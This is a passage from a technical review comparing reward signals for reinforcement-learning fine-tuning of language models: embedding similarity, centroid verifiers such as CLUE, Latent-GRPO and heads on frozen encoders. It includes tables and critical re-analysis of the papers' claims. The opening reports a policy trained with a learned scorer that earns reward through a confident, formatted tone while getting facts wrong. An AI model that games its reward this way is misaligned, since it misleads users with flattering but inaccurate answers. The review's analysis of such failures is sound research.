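The PrefBERT policy's printed answers begin with "Certainly!" and contain promises of things like "insightful clarity". The policy uses headings, lists and similar formatting in 81% of its answers, compared with 29% before training. When asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, it describes a technology entrepreneur, while the reference describes a film actor. Li, Chang and colleagues present this answer as an improvement over the untrained model's, although the untrained model calls him an actor and keeps to the three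 sentences the prompt asked for. A trained scorer that uses a reference can evidently still reward a confident tone over agreement with the reference.

### A reward for exam explanations

The strongest result in favour of an untrained similarity measure comes from a much narrower task. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams and explain its answers. They took an Italian version of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, trained it further on 28 textbooks, and then fine-tuned it on exam questions with explanations written by tutors. Finally, they trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using six outputs per question.

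The similarity reward compares the embedding of the model's explanation, $v$, with that of the tutor's explanation, $a$. The encoder is a pretrained network with 600 million parameters. Pappone and colleagues describe no further training of it, so it is frozen in the strict sense.

Explanations of exam questions all resemble one another to some extent, so their cosines are high even when they concern different questions. To correct for this, the researchers average the embeddings of random texts from the dataset to get a generic vector $m$, and subtract each output's similarity to it:

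$$R_{\text{sim}}=4\,\big[\cos(v,a)-\cos(v,m)\big]$$

Subtracting each output's similarity to the generic vector can change the ranking, because that similarity varies between outputs. GRPO would cancel a constant subtracted from every output. With all vectors scaled to length one, the reward is a linear head with weights $4(a-m)$. Rocamonde and colleagues' full goal-baseline correction for robot poses subtracts a description of a default scene and ranks outputs in much the same way.

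The total reward adds three other terms, without weights. The model earns 1 point for choosing the correct answer, 1 point for using the required tags, and a further reward for including a non-empty block of reasoning. Three invented outputs that all meet the format requirements show how the main terms combine:

| Output | Similarity to the tutor's text | Similarity to the generic vector | $R_{\text{sim}}$ | Correct answer | Sum |
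|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 1 | 1.48 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.80 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |

Output A is closest to the tutor's explanation, but B gets a higher similarity reward because A also resembles any other exam explanation. C gets the highest similarity reward but ranks last overall because its answer is wrong. Pappone and colleagues chose the factor of 4 so that the similarity reward mostly falls between 0 and 1. Within that range, the similarity reward can determine the ranking of two well-formatted outputs that are both right or both wrong, but it can't rank a wrong one above a right one.

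With the correction, a copy of the tutor's explanation no longer earns the highest possible reward, because an embedding can earn more by moving further from the generic vector. If $a$ and $m$ have a cosine of 0.7, a perfect copy earns 1.2, while a vector pointing exactly along $a-m$ would earn about 3.1. Real text may never get near that point, and Pappone and colleagues saw the reward stay in its intended range. Longer training could push it out of that range, and a similarity reward well above 1 could outweigh a wrong answer.

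Pappone and colleagues used three language models to compare pairs of answers to questions in logic, mathematics and physics, then converted the results to Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| GRPO with similarity | 1554.4 |
| GRPO with similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507.1 |
| Textbooks only | 1503.8 |
| Textbooks, then tutors' explanations | 1484.7 |
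| GRPO with a language model's scores | 1480.6 |
| Baseline | 1466.8 |

On the usual Elo scale, the lead of 47.3 points over ROUGE-L means that the judges would prefer the similarity-trained model's answer about 57% of the time. They would prefer it to the baseline's answer about 62% of the time. These gains are moderate. The similarity reward mainly changed how the model explained its answers, and didn't make it more accurate than the alternatives did. Accuracy was 58.1% with similarity and 58.0% with either ROUGE-L or a language model's scores, compared with 46.5% for the baseline. Similar accuracy across the three trained versions is to be expected from the example above, since they all include the same reward for a correct answer.

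Pappone and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on preferences. In one version, a language model supplied the scores, but it had not been trained on preferences for this task, so its weak result is little evidence of how well a trained scorer could have done.

### Thresholds for low-resource languages and new domains

A similarity can also be too low to be informative. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, the task is to teach Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The model starts out so weak in Tibetan that the researchers first fine-tune it on 5,000 examples, just to get usable output. They set the threshold $\tau$ at roughly the similarity the model reaches after this step. Only similarity above the threshold counts, and the total reward is

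$$R=1.5\,\max\!\Big(0,\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\Big)+R_{\text{lang}}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity to the reference, and $R_{\text{lang}}$ is 1 if the output stays in one language and 0 if it mixes languages, based on a simple check of the writing system. The encoder handles both Tibetan and Chinese, so an output that mixes them can have the right meaning and a high similarity.

Because the reward also includes a language term, the rescaling changes how much similarity counts relative to the language check. At an illustrative threshold of 0.55, dividing by $1-\tau$ multiplies each difference in similarity by 2.2. An output in the right language with a similarity of 0.55 earns 1.0, and a mixed-language output with a similarity of 0.90 earns 1.17. With these weights, a mixed-language output can earn the higher reward if its meaning is close enough to the reference, even though the paper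 calls the language check a hard constraint.

Before freezing the encoder for policy training, the researchers adapted a Tibetan-capable model to sentences and trained it on Chinese–Tibetan translation pairs, so that a sentence's embedding lies close to that of its translation. This required parallel texts rather than human preferences. A developer who wants a similarity reward for a poorly supported language may need to do the same.

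The main baseline is direct fine-tuning on all the same data. CMRC, a Chinese reading-comprehension test, measures how much of its earlier ability the model retains.

| Task and measure | After 5,000 examples | Similarity reward | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation: similarity to reference | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Translation: GPT-5.2's preference | – | 33.5% | 59.2% |
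| Translation: CMRC average | – | 46.97 | 41.82 |
| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines: similarity to reference | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |
| Headlines: GPT-5.2's preference | – | 51.2% | 35.1% |
| Headlines: CMRC average | – | 45.10 | 44.20 |

Training on the similarity reward improved performance on both translation and headline writing. But direct fine-tuning did better on every measure of translation, including the similarity that the reward was designed to raise. A text usually has only a few good translations, so copying the reference is a reasonable way to learn. There are many good headlines for a story, and GPT-5.2 clearly preferred the ones from the similarity-trained model, although they had less in common with the references.

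The similarity-trained translator also kept more of its Chinese reading ability than the directly fine-tuned one. The paper credits this to the reward and to GRPO's limits on how far the policy can move. But direct fine-tuning ran for three passes over the data with a learning rate 40 times as high as GRPO's, so part of the advantage may simply come from smaller updates, which cause less forgetting. A fine-tuning run with a lower learning rate and fewer passes could have separated these effects.

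For translation, the researchers also tried replacing the embedding similarity reward with BLEU while keeping the language check, a crude rule about the writing system. This lowered the final similarity from 0.716 to 0.638, though the encoder that measured it also supplied the similarity reward, which gives that reward an advantage. With BLEU and embedding similarity but no language check, the similarity fell to 0.231, and the model often mixed Tibetan with Chinese. For this task, the language check mattered more than the choice between the two similarity measures.

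Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, use a threshold more drastically, giving an output +1 if its score exceeds the threshold and −1 if it doesn't. They train vision-language models to answer questions about medical images and geometry. The score combines the cosine between sentence embeddings of the output and the reference with two factual checks. One uses a separate language model to detect whether the two texts imply or contradict each other, and the other compares the names and other entities in them.

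Thresholding the similarity score discards differences between outputs on the same side of the threshold. Suppose four outputs score 0.52, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.50, all four earn +1, which gives GRPO no training signal. With a threshold of 0.60, two earn +1 and two earn −1, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. With a threshold of 0.75, all four earn −1, and there is again no signal. A threshold is therefore useful only while it separates the policy's better outputs from its worse ones, so Yan and colleagues raise it as training progresses. Early in training, they also give the model the beginning of the reference answer and have it write only the rest, which makes success more common.

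Yan and colleagues report that the resulting models roughly match direct fine-tuning in the new domain and retain more general ability. The method combines several rewards with a special training schedule, so the result can't show how much the embedding similarity contributed.

### A distance with trained weights

Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim for embedding rewards in *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning*. Their reward is a weighted distance between the embeddings of the model's answer and the correct answer from the training data. They report that, on one reasoning task, training with this reward matched training with ground-truth rewards.

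*Model-based Reinforcement Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Benechehab, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes its rewards as learned, so this result does not show what a frozen similarity can achieve. The thesis uses bilevel optimisation to learn reward functions from supervised data. An inner problem trains a policy on a given reward, and an outer problem adjusts the reward according to how the resulting policy turns out.

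A closely related paper, *From Data to Rewards* (2025), shows what can be trained in such a reward. It studies a version of the problem simple enough to solve exactly, with a reward of the form

$$r(\hat y,y)=-(\hat y-y)^{\top}U(\hat y-y)$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's output, $y$ is the example from the data, and the matrix $U$ sets how much each kind of deviation costs. For normally distributed data, the best $U$ is proportional to the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. Deviations therefore cost less in directions where the data themselves vary a lot.

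As an invented example, suppose that good answers have a variance of 0.04 along a wording axis and 0.01 along a content axis. Weighting squared differences by the inverse variances gives weights of 25 and 100. An answer that differs from the reference by 0.2 in wording then loses 1 point, and one that differs by 0.2 in content loses 4. With an unweighted distance, the two answers would get the same score.

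In Benechehab and colleagues' language-model experiment, the trained part was therefore most likely the weights in the distance. The reward needs no human preferences, but it is trained on labelled answers, so it belongs with the trained scorers rather than the untrained similarities. If the result holds on other tasks, it would fit the image experiments with CLIP, where the frozen embeddings contained useful information that the original similarity weighted badly.

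### Why the results disagree

The favourable studies mostly compared similarity with different alternatives from the unfavourable one. Li, Chang and colleagues compared it with a reward model trained on preferences. Pappone and colleagues compared it with word overlap and a prompted language model, the Tibetan study with direct fine-tuning and BLEU, and Benechehab and colleagues with a ground-truth reward. A similarity reward could beat word overlap in all these experiments and still perform worse than a good trained scorer.

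The quality of the references probably explains, at least in part, why training with BERTScore made a policy worse, which the previous point doesn't explain. The table breaks down GPT-4's ratings for the smaller policy by prompt source.

| Training of the 1.5B policy | ELI5 | LongForm | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 2.26 | 3.44 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.34 | 1.86 | 3.05 |
| Direct fine-tuning on the references | 2.18 | 2.15 | 3.33 |
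| PrefBERT reward | 4.10 | 2.96 | 3.89 |

Training on BERTScore did by far the most damage on ELI5, whose references are casual Reddit comments, some of them probably wrong. Direct fine-tuning trains a model to imitate these references as closely as it can, and on ELI5 the BERTScore policy ended up almost as low as the fine-tuned model. An answer identical to the reference earns the highest possible BERTScore, so the reward can make a good policy worse by training it to match a reference that is worse than its own answers.

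PrefBERT used the same references and raised the ELI5 rating by half a point, so poor references alone don't make a reward ineffective. PrefBERT had learned from ratings which kinds of similarity to a reference matter, whereas BERTScore rewards all similarity, including similarity to a reference's careless style.

If reference quality is the main factor, a similarity reward should help or hurt in the same cases as direct fine-tuning on the references. This holds for the smaller policy here, for both Tibetan tasks, and for Chang and colleagues' BLEU experiments, where good references improved the Qwen models with either method. In the Italian experiment, however, fine-tuning on the tutors' explanations lowered the Elo rating by 19 points, and the similarity reward then raised it by 70. The explanations were evidently useful as a standard for judging the model's own attempts, even though training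 the model to copy them had not helped.

The reward for correct answers might account for that exception, since it kept the Italian model from the worst effect of a similarity reward, scoring a wrong answer in familiar wording above a correct one. It can't explain why embedding similarity beat ROUGE-L, because both versions included it. It also isn't always necessary, since the Tibetan models improved without any check on correctness, although they did need a check on the language.

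Policy size could also explain why the results differ. Training with BERTScore as the reward lowered GPT-4's rating of the 1.5B policy by 0.74 but lowered its rating of the 3B policy by only 0.10, and the two favourable studies with full results used policies with four and eight billion parameters. The smaller policy was able to learn, since both trained rewards improved it more than they improved the larger one. It may have optimised each reward further, whether the reward was good or bad. This remains a guess because only two sizes were tested in the same experiment.

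The tasks with favourable results are also narrower. Exam explanations have a common structure, and a headline is a single line, while the prompts in the unfavourable study range from science questions to customer-service strategies. An encoder may separate better outputs from worse ones more easily on a narrow task, but none of these studies varied the breadth of the task while holding the references constant. Chang and colleagues also used broad prompts, and similarity to good references still improved their models.

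The choice of judge has the largest effect on the comparison with a conventional reward model. GPT-4 rated the 3B policy trained with the conventional model 0.50 points above the BERTScore policy, while people rated it 0.68 points below. The favourable Elo ratings and headline preferences come from two studies that used language-model judges and no human ones. Length bias is less likely to have raised the scores of similarity-trained policies in those studies, because training on a reference tends to keep answers near the reference's length. But language models may also have a common bias toward a certain style of explanation.

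## Scoring reasoning by distance to past successes and failures

A developer usually has no reference answer for a new mathematics problem. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a record of the model's earlier attempts at other problems. Its scorer, a centroid verifier, compares the model's hidden states on a new solution with their average over past successes and their average over past failures. These two averages are the same for every prompt, like the weights of a reward head.

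### From a chain of reasoning to two distances

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, the token's hidden state at that layer. CLUE (Clustering and Experience-based Verification) needs a reasoning model, which writes out its working between two markers before it gives an answer. The program reads the hidden states of all layers at the opening marker and again at the closing marker. The difference represents the solution:

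$$x=h_{\text{end}}-h_{\text{start}}$$

The states at the opening marker already depend on the problem, so Liang and colleagues subtract them to isolate the change the reasoning produced.

They took their record of past attempts from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, for the years 1983 to 2023, and from the harder levels of MATH, another collection of competition problems. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers against the known ones. From these solutions they drew 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect ones at random and averaged each group, which gives a success centroid $s$ and a failure centroid $f$. The distance from a new solution to a centroid is the ordinary Euclidean distance in each layer, averaged over the $L$ layers:

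$$d(x,s)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|x_l-s_l\|$$

CLUE classifies a solution as correct if $d(x,s)$ is smaller than $d(x,f)$. When it ranks several solutions to one problem, it sorts them by $d(x,s)$ alone, smallest first, so the 10,000 incorrect solutions do not affect the ranking.

CLUE uses labels but no gradients, and Liang and colleagues describe it as both supervised and training-free. Labeling the 20,000 solutions required correct answers to the old problems, but nobody had to judge each solution by eye.

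### Two averages make a linear head

Suppose first that CLUE used squared distances, with all the layers joined into one long vector. The amount by which a solution is closer to success than to failure would be

$$\|x-f\|^2-\|x-s\|^2=2\,x\cdot(s-f)+\|f\|^2-\|s\|^2$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ cancels, leaving the dot product of $x$ with a fixed vector, plus a constant. This is a linear head whose weights are the success average minus the failure average. It closely resembles the corrected rewards for robot poses and exam explanations, which subtract a generic anchor from a specific one.

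A centroid verifier with squared distances has the same weights as a linear reward head after one step of Bradley–Terry training. If the head starts from zero, that step counts every pair equally, so it moves the weights along the average difference between a success and a failure, which is $s-f$.

The averages ignore how much each feature varies, a weakness that later steps would correct. Suppose that successes and failures differ by 2 on a style axis and by 1 on a correctness axis, and that solutions have standard deviations of 10 and 1 on those axes. The centroid head then has weights (2, 1). The two groups' average scores differ by 5, but scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20, so with normally distributed values the head classifies only 55% of solutions correctly. A head that ignored style would classify 69% correctly.

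CLUE's actual distance is not squared, so the linear head is only an approximation. For a single layer,

$$\|x_l-f_l\|-\|x_l-s_l\|=\frac{2\,x_l\cdot(s_l-f_l)+\|f_l\|^2-\|s_l\|^2}{\|x_l-f_l\|+\|x_l-s_l\|}$$

The numerator is the linear head again. The denominator is always positive, so with one layer both rules give every solution the same label. With several layers, the denominator reduces the weight of layers where the solution is far from both centroids. For example, suppose a solution's distances to the success and failure centroids are 1.0 and 1.4 in one layer and 10.2 and 10.0 in another. The average distances are 5.6 and 5.7, so the unsquared rule labels the solution a success, but the sums of squared distances are 105.0 and 102.0, so the squared rule labels it a failure.

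The ranking rule does not use a failure centroid, so the $\|x\|^2$ term does not cancel. Even with squared distances, the rule would combine similarity to past successes with a penalty on solutions whose hidden states changed a lot. Liang and colleagues do not report a ranking by the difference between the distances to the success and failure centroids.

### Classifying single solutions

The first test measures whether CLUE can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Two reasoning models, Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B, each wrote 64 solutions to every AIME problem from 2024 and 2025. The test compares CLUE with GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model from 2024, which received either the whole solution or only the text after the reasoning. The second column of the table shows what a scorer would get by giving every solution the more common label, calculated from each model's average accuracy.

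| Solutions | Same label for all | CLUE | GPT-4o, final text only | GPT-4o, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 80.9% | 58.6% | 47.5% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 85.2% | 59.2% | 47.1% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 81.1% | 80.1% | 64.3% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 77.7% | 73.0% | 59.3% |

CLUE is 20 to 26 points better than a constant label for Nemotron, but only about 2 points better for Polaris, which solves most of the problems. GPT-4o is a weak baseline on these problems, since it does worse than the constant label in most cases.

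For Polaris, the constant label is a harsh standard because it is always "correct" and so catches no wrong solutions. Averaging the accuracy on correct solutions with the accuracy on incorrect ones gives any constant label 50%. By that measure, CLUE gets 70.4% for Polaris on AIME 2024, so its distances do carry information about correctness. GPT-4o, given the final text, gets 73.7% and recognises 63.1% of the wrong solutions, compared with CLUE's 51.3%.

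Outside mathematics the signal is weaker. Liang and colleagues computed new centroids from 5,000 questions in WebInstruct, a collection that covers physics, law, finance and the humanities, and tested them on another 1,000. CLUE judged 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions correctly, compared with 54.0% for GPT-4o. They call this evidence strong, but the results list counts of 1,263 and 2,737 for Nemotron, and if these are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, labelling every solution incorrect would score 68.4%. For Polaris, the counts are 1,584 and 2,024, so a constant label would score 56.1%, about 3 points below CLUE's 59.2%.

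Even the good results for Nemotron may overstate how well CLUE judges reasoning. Most of the correct solutions in the record come from easy problems and most of the incorrect ones from hard problems, so the two centroids probably differ in difficulty as well as correctness. In a hypothetical test, a model attempts ten problems 64 times each. It solves five of them 60 times each and the other five only 4 times each. A scorer that could only tell hard problems from easy ones would label 94% of the solutions correctly, yet it would give every solution to the same problem the same score. Subtracting the states at the opening marker may remove some of this effect, but the states at the closing marker also depend on the problem. Ranking solutions to the same problem is a better test because the difficulty is the same for all of them.

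### Choosing among 64 attempts

In the ranking test, CLUE ranks the 64 solutions to each problem. One version keeps the top solution, and another takes a majority vote among the top 16. The baseline is a majority vote among all 64. This test adds a third model, DeepSeek-8B, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPQA, CLUE still uses its centroids from mathematics. The table shows the number of questions answered correctly, calculated from the published percentages. AIME has 30 problems a year, and the GPQA percentages are consistent with a set of 198 questions.

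| Model and test | Vote among all 64 | CLUE's top solution | Vote among CLUE's top 16 | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 17 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 24 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 27 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
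| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 88 | 92 | 88 | 166 |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 112 | 104 | 118 | 175 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 121 | 112 | 124 | 188 |

The first row is the paper's headline result, an increase from 56.7% to 70.0%, or four more problems solved out of 30. If the two methods differed only on those four problems, a result this one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. The gains in the other AIME rows range from zero to two problems.

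Voting among CLUE's top 16 never does worse than the full vote, and that consistency is more convincing than any single row. It solves 137 problems instead of 128 over the six AIME rows, and correctly answers 330 questions instead of 321 on GPQA. The rows are not independent, because the three models worked on the same questions.

The column for the top solution shows the effect of the distance more clearly, because it involves no voting. Picking a Nemotron solution at random would solve 13.5 of the 2024 problems on average, and CLUE's choice solves 20. The distance must therefore capture something about the solutions besides the difficulty of the problem. On the 2025 problems, random choice from the same model's solutions would solve 10.5 on average and CLUE's choice solves only 12, although 19 problems had at least one correct solution. This gain is modest for a scorer that classified 85.2%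 of the same solutions correctly, and it fits the suspicion that much of that accuracy came from recognising hard problems.

On GPQA, the Polaris solution that CLUE ranked highest was correct 52.5% of the time, less often than a random one (55.2%). Distance to the centroid of past successes in mathematics evidently could not identify a good answer to a science question in this test. It could still improve the vote, perhaps by removing some of the worst attempts.

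Liang and colleagues also compared CLUE with DeepConf, which ranks solutions by the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The two performed about equally on DeepSeek-8B, but on Nemotron's 2025 solutions, DeepConf solved 9 problems and CLUE's vote solved 13. Word probabilities may be less reliable in Nemotron, the smaller model.

None of the baselines in the 2025 paper is a trained reward model or a trained head on the same hidden states. The abstract of a later version, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, ACL 2026), repeats the increase from 56.7% to 70.0% and mentions no comparison with either. It is more cautious than the earlier abstract, describing "measurable geometric differences" instead of a "geometrically separable signature" of correctness and restricting the method to tasks where success can be checked reliably. Other papers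 do test trained scorers of hidden states. *HSRM* (2026) compares one with reward models that score text, and *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* (2026) reports small ones that match reward models up to 810 times their size.

### Why the training of the model may matter

A centroid verifier can only work if the model's hidden states differ between right and wrong reasoning. Liang and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning increases this difference. A model trained by imitation sees mostly correct solutions and learns to continue them, so it rarely has to represent an error as an error. In reinforcement learning with checked answers, the model makes its own mistakes and the algorithm lowers their probability, so the training signal contrasts right solutions with wrong ones.

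To test this, they used two models trained by imitation, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-4B, and two trained by reinforcement learning, Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B. They fed one model's solutions through another model and ranked them by the second model's hidden states. When the imitation-trained models' solutions to AIME 2024 were ranked by those models' own hidden states, the vote among the top 16 did no better than the ordinary majority vote. Ranking by Nemotron's hidden states raised DeepSeek-7B's result from 76.7% to 80.0%, and ranking by Polaris's raised Qwen3-4B's from 80.0% to 83.3%.

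Each of these improvements is one problem out of 30. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it, and the models also differ in size and training data. A better test would train one model both ways on the same problems and compare how well the two classes separate.

Liang and colleagues also measured the distance between the two centroids in each layer. It grows with depth and usually peaks in the last layers. In two-dimensional plots, the classes overlap in early layers and form distinct clusters in the final one. Liang and colleagues conclude that deeper layers encode correctness more clearly. The plots support this better than the raw distances do, because the distance between two averages also grows if the hidden-state vectors get longer. A measure of separation would have to divide that distance by the spread within each class.

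### Distance as a training reward

CLUE only selects finished solutions, and nobody seems to have published a training run that uses distance to its labelled centroids as the reward. One obstacle is that training changes the model's hidden states, so centroids computed beforehand would become outdated unless a frozen copy of the original model processed every new solution.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, avoid this problem by computing a new centroid, without labels, for every group of outputs during GRPO. Their method, Latent-GRPO, takes the final hidden state of each output's last token and scales it to length one. It averages these vectors, then recomputes the average about five times, each time giving more weight to outputs near the previous average. Outputs farther from the resulting centroid get lower rewards.

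The centroid therefore represents agreement within the group, and the method works only if agreement indicates correctness. Zhang and colleagues support this assumption with 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The 913 correct ones lay at an average distance of 0.249 from the centroid, and the 34 incorrect ones at 1.029. But over 90% of the solutions were correct, so any average would lie near the correct ones.

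A harder problem could reverse the result. Suppose that five of eight outputs share the same mistake and have nearly the same hidden state, while the three correct outputs form a second cluster. The repeated weighting moves the centroid towards the five wrong outputs, so they get rewards near 1 and the correct ones get rewards near 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of about 0.77 and −1.29, and the policy learns the mistake. If the wrong outputs scatter widely, as Zhang and colleagues report that they usually do, the centroid may still move towards the correct minority.

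The method also rescales each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, which makes practically no difference under GRPO. Even a group of eight correct outputs yields positive and negative advantages, because one of them always lies farthest from the centroid.

The reported results are mixed. In the main comparison, Latent-GRPO did better than training with rewards from GPT-4o for all three sizes of Qwen3 and all three datasets. It also did better than training with rewards from a program that checked answers against the correct ones. This is surprising, since the program had labels that the centroid lacks, and the program's baseline looks unreliable. With its rewards, the policy with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 42.1% on MATH, while the one with 0.6 billion reached 55.6%.

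A separate evaluation on other benchmarks includes the untrained models. Its average score covers two years of AIME, MATH-500 and two tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Policy and test | Untrained | GPT-4o as the reward | Latent-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, MATH-500 | 77.6 | 65.9 | 67.3 |
| 0.6B, average of five tests | 39.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| 1.7B, MATH-500 | 93.4 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| 1.7B, average of five tests | 59.1 | 61.5 | 61.6 |
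| 4B, MATH-500 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 97.5 |
| 4B, average of five tests | 78.5 | 80.0 | 81.9 |

The smallest policy lost 10 points on MATH-500, although Zhang and colleagues describe their method as consistently maintaining or improving on the untrained models. The middle-sized policy got worse on all three mathematics tests, and its average rose only because of the two general tests. Rewards from GPT-4o did similar damage to the smallest policy, so the distance reward may not be the main cause of its decline. Only the largest policy improved on every test, which would fit a reward based on agreement, since a stronger model agrees on the right answer more often.

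Other researchers use hidden states in training but rely on an outside check for correctness. *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards outputs for having similar hidden states only if a verifier has confirmed they are correct, so a shared mistake isn't rewarded. Hajrullahu (2025), in a master's thesis, recorded changes in hidden states while a model trained on a reward for accuracy and format. Outputs with stronger internal signals were substantially more likely to be correct, but a correlation under one reward doesn't show what would happen if the signal became the reward. *Hista and Numca* (2026) and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* use hidden states to estimate the expected reward, which helps the algorithm determine whether an output did better or worse than usual.

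## Training only a head on a frozen encoder

A centroid verifier resembles a linear head after a single training step. A developer can keep training that head while the encoder stays frozen. Comparing the result with a scorer whose encoder was also trained helps show whether an untrained similarity score falls short because of its weights or because of the embeddings.

### Few labels and many labels

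Sun and colleagues tested heads on embeddings from Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. One head was their small three-layer network, and the other was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. For comparison, they trained two reward models, one from GPT-2, an older language model, and one from Gemma-2B itself using LoRA. The comparison with the Gemma-2B reward model is more useful because it and the heads start from the same encoder.

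The prompts came from Anthropic-HH, a dataset with one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Language models wrote ten answers to each prompt, and an existing reward model replaced human annotators in labelling which of two answers was better. This made it possible to vary the number of labelled pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 45%.

Both heads beat GPT-2 in every setting, and their results varied less between runs. They matched or beat Gemma-2B with LoRA when labels were few or unreliable. They kept up with it throughout on harmlessness but fell behind on helpfulness, where the LoRA model gained more from additional and cleaner labels. Sun and colleagues report these results as charts, so the sizes of the gaps are hard to state.

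In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) give numbers for a similar comparison, but with full fine-tuning. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,000 labelled pairs, then enlarged the training set with more answers that the model wrote and an existing reward model ranked. Each trained scorer picked the best of 16 answers to every test prompt, and a separate reward model, used as the standard of quality, scored the chosen answers. HH-RLHF is the dataset Sun and colleagues used, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts.

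| Training data | HH-RLHF: head only | HH-RLHF: full fine-tuning | TL;DR: head only | TL;DR: full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs | 1.43 | 1.49 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Twice as many | 1.51 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Four times | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Eight times | 1.73 | 1.93 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

With 1,000 pairs, the head is slightly behind full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly ahead on the other. With 8,000, full fine-tuning leads modestly on both. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.20 means the higher-scoring answer has a 55% chance of being preferred.

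LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at almost every size. On HH-RLHF with the largest training set, it reached 1.61, less than the head did. Sun and colleagues' comparison with LoRA may therefore understate what an updated encoder can achieve.

Tao and colleagues raised the head's scores a great deal without changing the encoder or writing any new text, so its lower scores don't prove that the embeddings were missing information. Their method, LENS, trains a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses each embedding to 16 numbers and then reconstructs it. One term in its loss pushes the compressed versions of preferred and rejected answers apart. LENS then adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers and reconstructs full embeddings from them, which gives additional preferred and rejected examples. Tao and colleagues prove that a new pair keeps the original pair's order if the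 original gap in reward is larger than the errors from the noise and the reconstruction.

With eight times the data, a head trained on these artificial embeddings scored 2.20 on HH-RLHF and 1.48 on TL;DR, higher than full fine-tuning on the enlarged text data. Adding noise directly to the embeddings hardly helped (1.46 and 0.79), so the gain depends on where the new points lie. The comparison with full fine-tuning isn't quite even, because the two scorers learned from different additional data. Fine-tuning the encoder in the usual way requires text, which the artificial embeddings don't have. But the frozen embeddings evidently contained enough information for a score of 2.20, and the head had lacked enough examples to learn it.

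### Hidden states of the model that wrote the answer

CLUE's averages could identify correct reasoning to some extent from a model's hidden states. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, trained a head on the same kind of data and compared it with several reward models. Their scorer, SWIFT, joins the hidden states from all layers at token $t$ into one long vector $h_t$. Two linear functions of this vector give the token a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1:

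$$r_t=w\cdot h_t+b,\qquad g_t=\sigma(u\cdot h_t+c),\qquad R=\frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

The weights let a few tokens determine the score. Suppose three tokens have rewards of 0.2, −1.0 and 0.4. Their plain average is −0.13, but with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is −0.74 because the head gives the middle token the most weight. In the examples that Guo and colleagues examined, numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer" had an unusually large influence, positive or negative.

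For each dataset, Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions with eight solutions each, labelled right or wrong by comparison with the known answer. Three language models with three to eight billion parameters wrote the solutions. The competing reward models each have about seven billion parameters or more and score the text of the solution. For one of them, Eurus-7B, the comparison also includes a version that Guo and colleagues trained further on the same questions and solutions. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly after choosing the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions, averaged over these three numbers of solutions and the three language models.

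| Test | SWIFT | Eurus-7B, further trained | Best of the other reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5% | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.0% | 88.4% | 85.4% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 72.8% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
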